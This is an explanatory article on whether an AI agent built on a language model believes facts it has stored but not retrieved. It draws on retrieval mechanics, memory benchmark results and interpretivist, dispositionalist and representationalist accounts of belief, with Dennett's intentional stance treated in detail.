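# Does an AI agent believe what it has stored but not retrieved? Interpretivist, dispositionalist and representationalist answers

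## What is unretrieved knowledge, and why is it disputed whether an agent believes it?

Unretrieved knowledge is information that an AI agent has saved but is not currently reading. Such an agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software around the model gives it a memory, tools and a loop in which to act, and the model and software together make up a scaffolded agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, similarly defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state.

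The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything else the agent has recorded stays in a store (files or a database outside the model) until a search procedure called the retriever copies an item into the window. An item that is in the store but not currently in the window is unretrieved content, and its wording has no effect on what the model writes.

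People believe many things they are not thinking about, and an agent might likewise believe facts it has stored but not retrieved. But retrieval sometimes fails. An agent may use a stored fact nearly every time someone asks about it, and hardly ever when the fact bears on some other task. When retrieval fails, the agent behaves as though it had never been told the fact. Whether it believes the fact the whole time, only while the text is in its context window, or never depends on what belief is, which philosophers dispute.

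### From a note to an action

In a hypothetical example, a user mentions a colleague's allergy in passing to an office assistant in March, and the assistant saves the note "Maria is severely allergic to shellfish". Several things have to happen before that note can affect a dinner booking in June.

1. The model produces a request to save the note, and the software writes it to the store.
2. The software indexes the note. The index may be a list of which words occur in which notes. It may also hold an embedding of each note, a long list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Some systems skip this step.
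3. When the booking request arrives, the software or the model turns it into a query, and the retriever looks for notes that match.
4. The software puts the text of the best matches into the context window, next to the request.
5. The model writes its next output with the note in view, for instance a message telling the restaurant about the allergy.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a memory feature in the company's Claude models, gives an example of the later steps. A user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude asks to see its memory directory, and the developer's application returns a list of two files, one of service guidelines and one of refund policies. Claude asks to open the guidelines, and the application returns their text, which includes a rule about addressing customers by first name. Claude then goes on to help with the ticket. It never opens the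 refund file, so that file's name is in the context window but its contents remain unretrieved. Throughout, the application reads and writes the files at Claude's request.

Ai (2026) draws the same boundary in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*. Ai defines memory as information outside the current call to the model that the system can write and later use in the context window. This definition is slightly broader than a store, since it also covers changes made to the model's own parameters after release. Ai lists five operations on memory: add, update, delete, search and use. The last two can fail separately, since a search can miss the right note, and a model can fail to use the right note even when it is in the context window.

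Some stored items never need a search. Anthropic says that Claude Code, a programming agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. More detailed notes are kept in separate topic files, which the agent opens only when it decides to. Similarly, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to put anything they want ChatGPT to always keep in mind into saved memories, because it does not remember every detail of past chats. The dispute concerns the topic files and the old chats. There would be little to argue about if the shellfish note loaded at the start of every session.

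### How a retriever ranks notes

The best-known ranking rule comes from Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who built a small simulated town whose inhabitants each ran on a language model. Every inhabitant had a "memory stream", a long list of dated sentences about what it had seen and done. The retriever scored each sentence like this:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

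Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves in roughly 138 hours. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns once, when the memory is new; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current query, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The retriever rescales each score so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The top-ranked memories that fit in the context window go into the prompt.

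Suppose the office assistant used this rule. Its last retrieval of the shellfish note was 200 hours ago, which gives a raw recency of 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.367, and the note has an importance of 9. Suppose also that raw recency in the store runs from 0.10 to 1.00, importance from 1 to 10, and similarity to the current request from 0.10 to 0.70. Someone asks for a dinner booking for Maria, and the note's similarity to that request is 0.60. Then:

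- recency = (0.367 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.30
- importance = (9 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.89
- relevance = (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60 ≈ 0.83

The score is 2.02 out of a possible 3. The agent also has a second note, about the caterer that a project team normally uses. It retrieved this note 10 hours ago, and the note's importance is 3. The table compares the two notes on two requests, using made-up similarities.

| Request | Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
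|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner booking for Maria | Shellfish allergy | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 2.02 |
| Dinner booking for Maria | Usual caterer | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| Lunch order for the project | Shellfish allergy | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| Lunch order for the project | Usual caterer | 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 2.17 |

Maria may well be on the project, but the lunch order does not contain her name, and the allergy note drops below the caterer.

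The retrieval rule has no minimum score, so whether the note is retrieved with a score of 1.44 depends on how many other notes score higher and how much room they take up. Two assistants could have the same note and receive the same request, but only the first might retrieve it because the second had stored more high-scoring notes during a busy week. Retrieval also affects later recency scores. A retrieved note returns to the top of the recency scale, while a note that is passed over keeps sinking. How readily this agent uses what it knows about Maria therefore depends partly on the note about her and partly on everything else in the store.

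According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory systems, most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. But a good deal of recent work lets the model run the search. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses its own keywords and, optionally, a date range. It gets back the five best-matching exchanges, with two neighbouring exchanges on either side of each. It saves what looks useful and can search again with different words, up to a total of four rounds. Later rounds exclude conversations that have already come up, so the model can't retrieve a fact from an unread part of one of them during the rest of that search. Li and colleagues treat the older method, with one query and one ranked list, as a limiting case of theirs.

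*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that has no index. It keeps a plain-text log of everything that happens. When the context window fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from that, and from then on it can search the log for patterns of characters. The match is literal, so a search for "Maria" or "allerg" would find the shellfish note but a search for "dietary" or "seafood" would not, although a person would see the connection at once.

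Under the 2023 rule, software scores every note for every query and may miss the right one by scoring it too low. When the model runs the search, it may miss the note because it never looks or looks under the wrong word. For the project lunch, it has to work out who will be eating, find the list of members, and then check the names for anything to do with food. But this kind of search leaves a trace that people can inspect. For example, when Claude searches a user's earlier chats, Anthropic shows the search in the conversation as a tool call.

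### The four rates

In the invented case, the office assistant also receives four kinds of request over many weeks, a hundred of each, and the note is relevant to all of them.

| Request | Acts on the note |
|---|---|
| Direct question about Maria's allergy | 98 of 100 |
| Open question about Maria's diet | 90 of 100 |
| Dinner booking that names Maria | 60 of 100 |
| Food order for a project she belongs to, without her name | 15 of 100 |

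When the search does not bring the note back, the agent acts as if there were no allergy, without hesitating or asking whether anyone has dietary needs. An agent acts on the note only if the note makes the difference to what it does, so a lunch order that happens to contain no shellfish does not count. In principle, one can easily check this by deleting the note and running the same request again. Ai makes the general point that experimenters can rerun an agent with a different memory state, a cleaner comparison than they can usually get with a person.

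All four numbers are made up, though the failure rates that researchers measure in real agents also vary a great deal from task to task. The task is realistic. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of a background process that writes ChatGPT's memories from past conversations, includes a similar one among its tests. A user who once said "I'm vegetarian" later asks for meal suggestions, and the test is whether the suggestions are vegetarian without a reminder from the user.

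Pooled, the four rates come to 263 of 400, or about 66%, but that figure depends on the even split between requests. In an office that places ten project orders for every direct question about the allergy, and makes no other relevant request, the same assistant acts on the same note about 23% of the time. An account of belief based on counting successes therefore has to specify which occasions count and how much weight each gets.

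### Standing and occurrent belief

Philosophers distinguish beliefs a person is currently thinking about from beliefs the person holds without thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, last substantially revised in 2023) illustrates this with Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought. When it comes to mind, he has the belief occurrently. The rest of the time he has it only as a standing belief (more often called "dispositional" in the entry), just as someone asleep can still be a person who runs a six-minute mile. A standing belief needs no present activity, but there must be some set of conditions under which the thought would come up.

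The entry also describes a common picture of how this works, the "warehouse" model, in which a standing belief is a representation of the fact stored in memory. When the mind retrieves it for use in reasoning or planning, the person has the occurrent belief until they move on to the next topic. This is almost literally true of a scaffolded agent. The shellfish note in the store would be the standing belief, and the same sentence in the context window, with the model drawing on it, would be something like the occurrent one.

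The warehouse model fits the office assistant less well than it seems to, because it assumes that retrieval works. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot believes that water is H₂O because it has stored a sentence to that effect and is disposed to access it "appropriately on relevant occasions". The office assistant easily meets that condition for direct questions, but mostly fails to meet it for project lunches, when the allergy could put Maria in hospital.

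Comparisons with people support both answers. A colleague who knows about Maria's allergy can forget it while ordering for a group, and most people would say that she knew but it slipped her mind. If she forgot it 85 times in 100, they would probably describe her differently, though it isn't obvious how. By contrast, a person who owns an encyclopedia does not believe everything printed in it, even though she would believe most of it if she looked it up. The office assistant is like the forgetful colleague because it has taken in the fact and used it many times since, but it also has to look the fact up, as the encyclopedia's owner does.

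### Three accounts of belief

Interpretivism holds that to believe something is to be well interpreted as believing it. Its best-known form is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that a system has a belief if attributing that belief captures a real pattern in what the system does.

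According to dispositionalism, believing something means having the right tendencies, such as agreeing with it when asked, relying on it when planning and being surprised if it turns out false. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, these tendencies involve private thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. A creature with only some of them is a borderline case of believing.

Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right causal role. The representation must also be ready for use in reasoning and in deciding what to do.

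Anyone who grants that agents can have beliefs will probably accept that the top row of the table of rates shows belief. The dispute is about the bottom row. An interpretivist will ask whether "it believes Maria is allergic" still helps to predict an agent that orders prawns for her team. A dispositionalist has to decide how many of the usual tendencies an agent can lack and still have the belief, and whether a failed search counts against it. For a representationalist, the sentence is stored word for word in all 85 misses, and the question is whether a sentence the agent so often fails to find plays the right role, or is even internal to the agent.

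Part of the disagreement is over how to interpret a failure. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow a distinction from the cognitive sciences between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a psychologist's test because she did not understand the question, and such a failure is weak evidence of what she can do. The 85 bad lunch orders might be failures of performance by an agent that believes Maria is allergic, or they might equally be evidence that the agent doesn't believe it, or doesn't fully believe it.

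### Whose belief?

The question is about the whole agent, meaning the model, software and store together. The four rates belong to that whole, and no part of it could produce them alone. The store contains the sentence about Maria but does nothing with it, while the model has the habit of searching but contains nothing about her. Yang and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, so that it would learn when and how to look things up. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes a general shift of cognitive burdens from the model's internal computation to lasting external structures. If that is right, questions about what an agent knows will increasingly concern more than its model.

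Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) choose the same subject in *AI Wellbeing*. They point out that language models by themselves cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans. The agents they discuss can, because each has files that record its observations and goals and a program that feeds those files to the model. They also make a separate and more contested claim, that a sentence in the memory stream is the best candidate for a belief.

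If the subject is the model alone, the note is outside the subject, like a sign on a wall. Suppose two assistants run on the same model, but only one has the shellfish note in its store. Between retrievals, the model is the same in both, so there is no standing belief about Maria to dispute. That leaves the questions of whether the model comes to believe the note while reading it, and whether it believes what it picked up in training, which is stored in its parameters and needs no retriever.

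Treating the model as the subject of belief is also awkward in practice, because one model commonly runs many agents at once. Suppose an assistant in one office has a note about a Maria who cannot eat shellfish, and an assistant in another has a note about a different Maria who orders oysters every Friday. The two agents can differ in what they believe about the Marias they work for, even though the same model runs both.

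## How reliably do agents act on what they have stored?

Measured success rates for memory systems range from below 40% to about 85%, depending on the task, the search method and how closely the request resembles the stored text. An agent can fail to use a stored item in three ways. The retriever may miss the item, or find it only when the query resembles its wording, or the item may reach the context window without affecting what the model writes.

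Researchers can tell these failures apart because they know which item contains the correct answer. They check whether the retriever returned that item, and in a separate run they give it directly to the model to see whether its response improves. An agent can also fail because it never saved the fact or has since overwritten it. In that case the store contains nothing for the agent to believe, but many published scores include these failures with the others.

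### Tests of long-term memory

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions for *LongMemEval* and scattered the answers through long chat histories. The simulated user mostly reveals facts in passing, for example by mentioning that he bought a car last month while asking for help with car insurance. The shorter histories have about 115,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read, roughly four for every three English words), and the longer ones about 1.5 million.

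In August 2024 the same researchers tried 97 of the questions on commercial assistants, with much shorter histories of three to six sessions. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly when it ran on GPT-4o and 71% on the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o with the whole history in its context window answered 92% correctly. At least some of this gap arose before any search, because ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on. These figures are dated, and *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts the published scores of memory systems on this test between 68% and 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test.

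*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to LongMemEval that tests memory of experience at work. It contains records of agents attempting tasks on customised shopping, forum and office websites, and 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer. Without the records, the best of seven large models got 14% from general knowledge. Each memory system takes in records of either 100 or about 500 attempts, and the larger set comes to about 115 million tokens. The system then receives a question and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, and the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, always writes the answer from that evidence.

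| Memory system | Correct, 100 attempts | Correct, 500 attempts | Seconds per question, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| One search over page records | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| One search over page records and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 |
| Several model-written queries over three indexes | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26.9 |
| Coding agent that searches files repeatedly | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177.2 |
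| The same agent with instructions, summaries and a helper script | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108.3 |

All of these tests consist of questions, and an agent that answers correctly may still fail to act on the fact when it is doing something else, as the office assistant does with project lunches. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo fall to between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena. LoCoMo tests memory for conversations of up to 35 sessions, while MemoryArena uses tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with memory, because MemoryArena's tasks involve browsing the web and planning under constraints, which are harder than answering questions.

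Other new tests look at what agents do with a memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, which scores the final state of a simulated world. In its hard tier, an agent passes only by acting on the latest stored value. The Memora test in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) also checks whether agents avoid using outdated memories. An agent that acts on an outdated address has still retrieved something, so counting successful searches would miss the error.

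### Items the search does not find

For the longer histories in the 2024 test, Wu and colleagues measured recall, the share of relevant items that the retriever returns. When the store held single exchanges, recall was 58% in the top five results and 69% in the top ten. They then extracted facts about the user from each exchange and added them to its index entry, which raised recall to 64% and 78%. So a decent retriever of that period still missed more than a fifth of the relevant items when it returned ten results.

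Recall gets worse when a task needs several items together. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, split 609 news articles into 6,296 passages and asked 50 questions that each needed two to four facts. Their retriever found at least one relevant passage far more often than it found all of them. On this test the retriever, not the model's reading, limited the score, even with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The project lunch also requires two items, the list of members and the note about Maria. If the assistant had an independent 80% chance of finding each, it would find both only 64% of the time.

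There is also a mathematical reason why some combinations of notes are hard to retrieve. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) consider a retriever that gives each note and each query a single embedding of *d* numbers, pictured as an arrow of length 1 in *d*-dimensional space. It returns the *k* notes out of *n* whose arrows line up best with the query's. The problem is to find how many dimensions the retriever needs so that, for every possible set of *k* notes, some query returns exactly that set.

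Suppose each wanted note must score at least 2γ higher than each unwanted one, so that small errors don't change the ranking. Take two sets of notes, where the first contains a note *i* that the second lacks, and the second contains a note *j* that the first lacks. Under the first set's query, *i* must score at least 2γ higher than *j*, and under the second set's query, *j* must score at least 2γ higher than *i*. The difference between their scores must therefore change by at least 4γ from one query to the other. The arrows for *i* and *j* are at most 2 apart, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart.

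Each set therefore needs its own query, and a ball of radius γ around one query cannot overlap the ball around another. All the balls also fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^*d* small balls. The number of possible sets cannot exceed this:

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

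With fewer dimensions, there is some set of notes that no query can retrieve with that margin. For γ = 0.1 and a store of 10,000 notes, a retriever that returns ten at a time needs at least 33 dimensions, and one that returns a thousand needs at least 1,354.

The models that Weller and colleagues tested have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so an office assistant that fetches ten notes is far from this limit. The formula underestimates how many dimensions are needed. It gives 4 for making every pair out of 100 documents retrievable, but when the researchers let a computer choose the arrows freely, it needed more than 18. Extrapolating from such runs, they still estimate that 1,024 dimensions would cover every pair from a store of about four million documents. The theorem also doesn't make any single note unreachable, because a query that points in exactly the same direction as a note ranks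 that note first.

Real embedding models do much worse than the theorem requires. Weller and colleagues built a dataset named LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct answers. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct answers in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best model found fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its top two results, although 12-dimensional vectors can solve it perfectly if their values are chosen freely. Training one model on similar examples barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when given all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once.

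LIMIT is harder to search than most agents' stores in one respect, because each description lists dozens of likes that a single embedding has to represent. "Maria is severely allergic to shellfish" is easier to retrieve when it is stored on its own line than when it is one item in a long profile of Maria.

### Items the search finds only under some wordings

BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues then replaced the items in the 46 descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and left the questions unchanged. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the score of Qwen3 Embedding, one of the embedding models, fell by 39%. The facts were the same in both versions, and a person who knew that Jon likes glasses would not be confused by a question about spectacles.

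A query may also mention something that the stored text leaves out. Banerjee and colleagues asked questions about scientific papers, identifying each paper by its first author or a few words of its title. A retriever that cuts papers into passages often loses that information, because a paragraph in the middle of a paper rarely names the paper's author. Similarly, a note that read "she can't have shellfish" would lack Maria's name if it was saved from a conversation that had named her three messages earlier.

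Dates cause similar trouble. If a user asks which restaurant the assistant recommended last weekend, the retriever has little to match because the old conversation doesn't contain the words "last weekend". Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o convert such phrases into date ranges and searched only within them, which improved recall on questions about time by 11% on average when each stored item was a single exchange. A much smaller model often got the dates wrong, so an agent's ability to find an item also depends on how well it interprets the request.

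### Items the model has in view but does not use

Retrieving more does not always improve answers. In one of the 2024 comparisons by Wu and colleagues, going from five retrieved sessions to ten raised recall from 73% to 86%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.0%. GPT-4o also answered 87% of the questions correctly when it saw only the relevant sessions, but 61% when it saw the entire 115,000-token history, which included those sessions.

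*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse with longer contexts even when retrieval is perfect. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that, with the right passage always present, other passages the retriever had picked did more harm than the same number of random ones. A retriever picks passages that look relevant, so the wrong ones it picks are especially distracting. Notes about other people's diets would interfere with the note about Maria more than notes about printer toner would.

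Wording also matters inside the context window. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. In one example, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade contains fish, much as it would have to connect a lunch order to an allergy. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

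Small models still do badly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, the same model scored 86.4% and 77.0% at those lengths. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how the model handles word positions, raised the first pair of scores to 56.5% and 29.1% without changing the text. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because the model did not pick out a sentence it could otherwise have used.

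Frontier models are much better, at least when the text is short. Banerjee and colleagues gave models a list of facts, about 2,000 tokens long, and questions that required combining two of them. Every frontier model they tested on this answered correctly and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time. Citations became much less reliable when the text contradicted what a model had learned in training. This matters for memory because the notes most worth keeping often contain information a model would not have guessed.

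In all these tests the question asks for the stored fact. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested whether models use a fact without being asked for it. A user states a preference, talks about other things, and then makes a request whose obvious answer would violate the preference. For instance, someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The whole conversation stays in the context window, so the model doesn't need to retrieve anything. The table shows how often three models respected the preference when users asked for restaurants while travelling. The reminder was one sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences, without repeating them.

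| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could clearly find and apply the preference, but it almost never did so without the reminder. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, so they probably could not find the preference at all. The reminder still helped o1-preview, the only one of the three models that reasons at length before answering.

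Cues other than reminders can also help a model act on a preference. Zhao and colleagues also gave six other models of that period four options, only one of which fitted the preference. In conversations about as long as the ten-turn ones, these models chose correctly between 42% and 74% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Stating further, unrelated preferences during the conversation also made one model more likely to respect the first one.

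These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would surely score higher. The experiment is still the clearest demonstration that a model can have a fact in its context and be able to use it, yet not use it because the request did not call for it.

### Representing what the agent has not observed

An agent that kept track of what it didn't know might ask about dietary needs before ordering lunch, even if its search had missed the allergy note. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant comparison, using "belief" in the technical sense of a probability distribution over possible states of the world.

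The agents had to find and use objects in two text games, one set in a household and the other in a ten-room house for science experiments. One version of the agent could consult a memory of everything it had observed. If it asked where the egg was before it had seen one, the memory returned only that it had not yet observed an egg. The other version had the same memory plus a list of places where the egg might be, with a probability for each. Whenever the agent searched a place and found no egg, the software removed that place from the list and recalculated the remaining probabilities.

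The second version did consistently better with both language models that Kumar and colleagues used for this comparison, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Memory alone helped in some settings but not all. In a further experiment, the researchers made some hiding places much more likely than others. Agents that saw only the list of possible places improved more slowly than agents that also saw the probabilities, but did about as well by the end.

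The list also contained information that the memory lacked, so the comparison is not quite between remembering and representing one's ignorance. Kumar and colleagues wrote the starting probabilities by hand from the game's rules, so the agent knew from the start where an egg could not be. In one household task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the list used up all its moves searching the wrong places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With the list, it eventually found the egg in the garbage can. Part of the advantage therefore came from knowing the game's rules, but a record of past observations still clearly leaves out something that agents can use.

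### Do misses follow a pattern?

A score of 70% could mean that the agent has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, or that it always gets the same seven questions in ten right and the other three wrong. The difference matters for a theory of belief, because in the first case the agent has every relevant tendency to some degree, while in the second it has most of them fully and lacks the rest.

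The evidence suggests that much of the variation comes from the cue rather than from chance. A retriever that ranks notes by a fixed formula gives the same result whenever it has the same query and the same store, so its misses are not random. Chance enters when a language model writes the query or the answer, because models usually pick their words partly at random. But replacing words with synonyms or adding a one-line reminder moved scores by tens of percentage points, even though the underlying facts stayed the same.

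In the newer memory test by Wu and colleagues, repeated searching reduced these misses. With 100 attempts in the store, wrong answers fell from 49% for the better single search to 25% for the best coding agent. Both searching errors and reading errors became less common. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repeated searching, because the coding agents ran on a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the single search used the question itself as its query. Repeated searching was also far slower, taking nearly two minutes per question instead of a fraction of a second.

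The improvement was uneven. Some questions ask directly about a detail of a website, such as which fields a form has. Others, called "gotchas", show a screenshot and a message from an inexperienced worker who is having trouble, and the system has to recognise which past experience applies.

| Evidence available to the answering model | Direct questions about details | Gotchas |
|---|---|---|
| One search over page records and notes | 52.4% | 41.4% |
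| Coding agent | 80.4% | 58.6% |
| Coding agent with instructions, summaries and a helper script | 82.0% | 48.3% |
| Correct evidence handed over by the researchers | 90.8% | 48.4% |

The gotcha scores in the first three rows are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that there were only 29 such questions, so the ten-point gap between the two coding agents would amount to three answers. The last row is more informative. With the right evidence in its context window, the answering model correctly answered nine in ten of the direct questions but only about half of the gotchas. The larger GPT-5.4-mini did no better on gotchas given the same kind of evidence. Better searching can't close the gap between direct questions and gotchas, because the models missed how the evidence applied to the situation.

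These tests also don't cover cases where an agent never searches. The coding agents always search because they are given a question and told to look for evidence. The office assistant is asked only to order lunch, so it may not search at all.

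## What does Dennett's intentional stance say such an agent believes?

On Dennett's account, the office assistant believes that Maria is allergic to shellfish if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts what the assistant does. Neither the stored note nor a failed search settles the question. If we attribute the belief, we can predict the assistant's answers to direct questions almost perfectly, but we predict its choices for project lunches very badly. Whether it has the belief therefore depends on how much error the best interpretation can contain.

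### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out the thing's physical make-up and the forces acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, its design is no longer a guide to what it will do, and the predictor has to return to the physical stance.

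Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing treats it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. They then predict that it will pursue its goals in light of those beliefs.

All three of Dennett's stances apply to the office assistant. In principle, a physicist could follow the currents through the chips in a data centre. An engineer could calculate the shellfish note's retrieval score and check whether the note will fit in the context window. A user simply reasons that the assistant wants to arrange a suitable dinner and knows about Maria's allergy, so it will tell the restaurant.

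For Dennett, a true believer is any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by taking the intentional stance. The system has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. The office assistant probably counts as a believer, because its users predict its emails, bookings and reminders all day by thinking about what they have asked for and what they have told it. The dispute is over whether it has the particular belief about Maria.

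The definition excludes some things, such as lecterns. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But the attribution adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put.

Dennett also answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict human behaviour from physics alone. If they had no use for beliefs, people might seem to be believers only from the viewpoint of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a pattern that is really there. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares, without seeing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, an engineer might trace how one request led the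 assistant to send one email, but someone who says "it knows about the allergy" can also predict the web form or phone message it would have produced if the restaurant had no email address.

### Which beliefs to attribute

Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. Experience matters because people normally come to know about what they have been in a position to observe. Someone who watched a friend load a gun will have trouble persuading anyone that she didn't know it was loaded. The rule is limited to relevant truths because people ignore a great deal that they could easily learn, such as the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room.

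By this rule the office assistant believes that Maria is allergic. A user told it so in March, and the fact is relevant to every meal it arranges for her. (If the user had been mistaken, Dennett would trace the resulting false belief to true ones, such as the belief that a user had said so.)

Dennett's rule contains no condition about retrieval, or even about storage. It would give the same result if the software had failed to save the note, as ChatGPT did in 2024 when it overwrote facts users had told it. The rule also leaves out much of what an agent stores. An agent that logs everything has a record of the order in which someone listed three printers, but the order has no bearing on its work, so the rule doesn't attribute a belief about it.

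He admits that the rule attributes "somewhat too much", because people forget things, even important ones. He treats this rule as a special case of a more basic one, which is to attribute the beliefs a system ought to have. The interpreter first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, and so believes everything that follows from its other beliefs, and then "revises downward as circumstances dictate". An ideally rational assistant that knew about the allergy and knew who was on the project would never order prawns for the team.

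Eighty-five failures in 100 project lunches are a good reason to revise downward, but *True Believers* has no rule for how far. An interpreter could stop attributing the belief about the allergy to the assistant, or keep attributing it and drop the assumption that the assistant draws the obvious conclusion. Dennett says that limited powers of inference raise "particularly knotty problems" and sets them aside, so the paper doesn't resolve the office assistant's case.

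### Where the stored sentence comes in

For Dennett, an interpreter first discovers that the intentional stance works on a system, and only then tries to interpret some of its internal states as representations. An internal state is a representation only because of its role in regulating what the system does. So finding the sentence about Maria in the store does not by itself show that the assistant believes it.

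Dennett illustrates this with a thermostat. The internal state of a simple thermostat is hardly about anything in particular, because the same device with a different sensor could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel at the best price, each addition would leave fewer other uses that suited it, until only one interpretation of its states was practically possible. By then it would have beliefs about heat and about the room, but there would be no single moment at which it began to represent them.

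By Dennett's standard, the shellfish note represents Maria's allergy because it guides the assistant's answers, not because it is an English sentence. If the assistant never consulted its store, the note would guide nothing. As it is, the note guides the assistant far more fully when someone asks directly about the allergy than when someone asks for help with a project lunch.

Dennett also warns against using sentences as the general model of belief, because language makes what people say more precise than what they think. A customer who asks for some baked beans would be puzzled if the waiter asked how many. An agent's notes could similarly mislead an interpreter about how precise its beliefs are. The note reads "Maria is severely allergic to shellfish", but the assistant might only take care with food whenever Maria's name comes up, which would fit a vaguer belief.

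Dennett thought it likely that the brain stores information in some language-like code. But he kept this separate from his claim that beliefs are a real pattern in behaviour, which he thought would be true even if nothing in the brain resembled a sentence.

### The compression test

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test of whether a pattern is really present in data. His example is six frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. A program filled each row by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots, which produced five black bars. It also added random noise, ranging from 1% of the dots in the cleanest frame to 50% in the noisiest. The bars are still visible at 25% noise, but at 50% the frame looks completely random.

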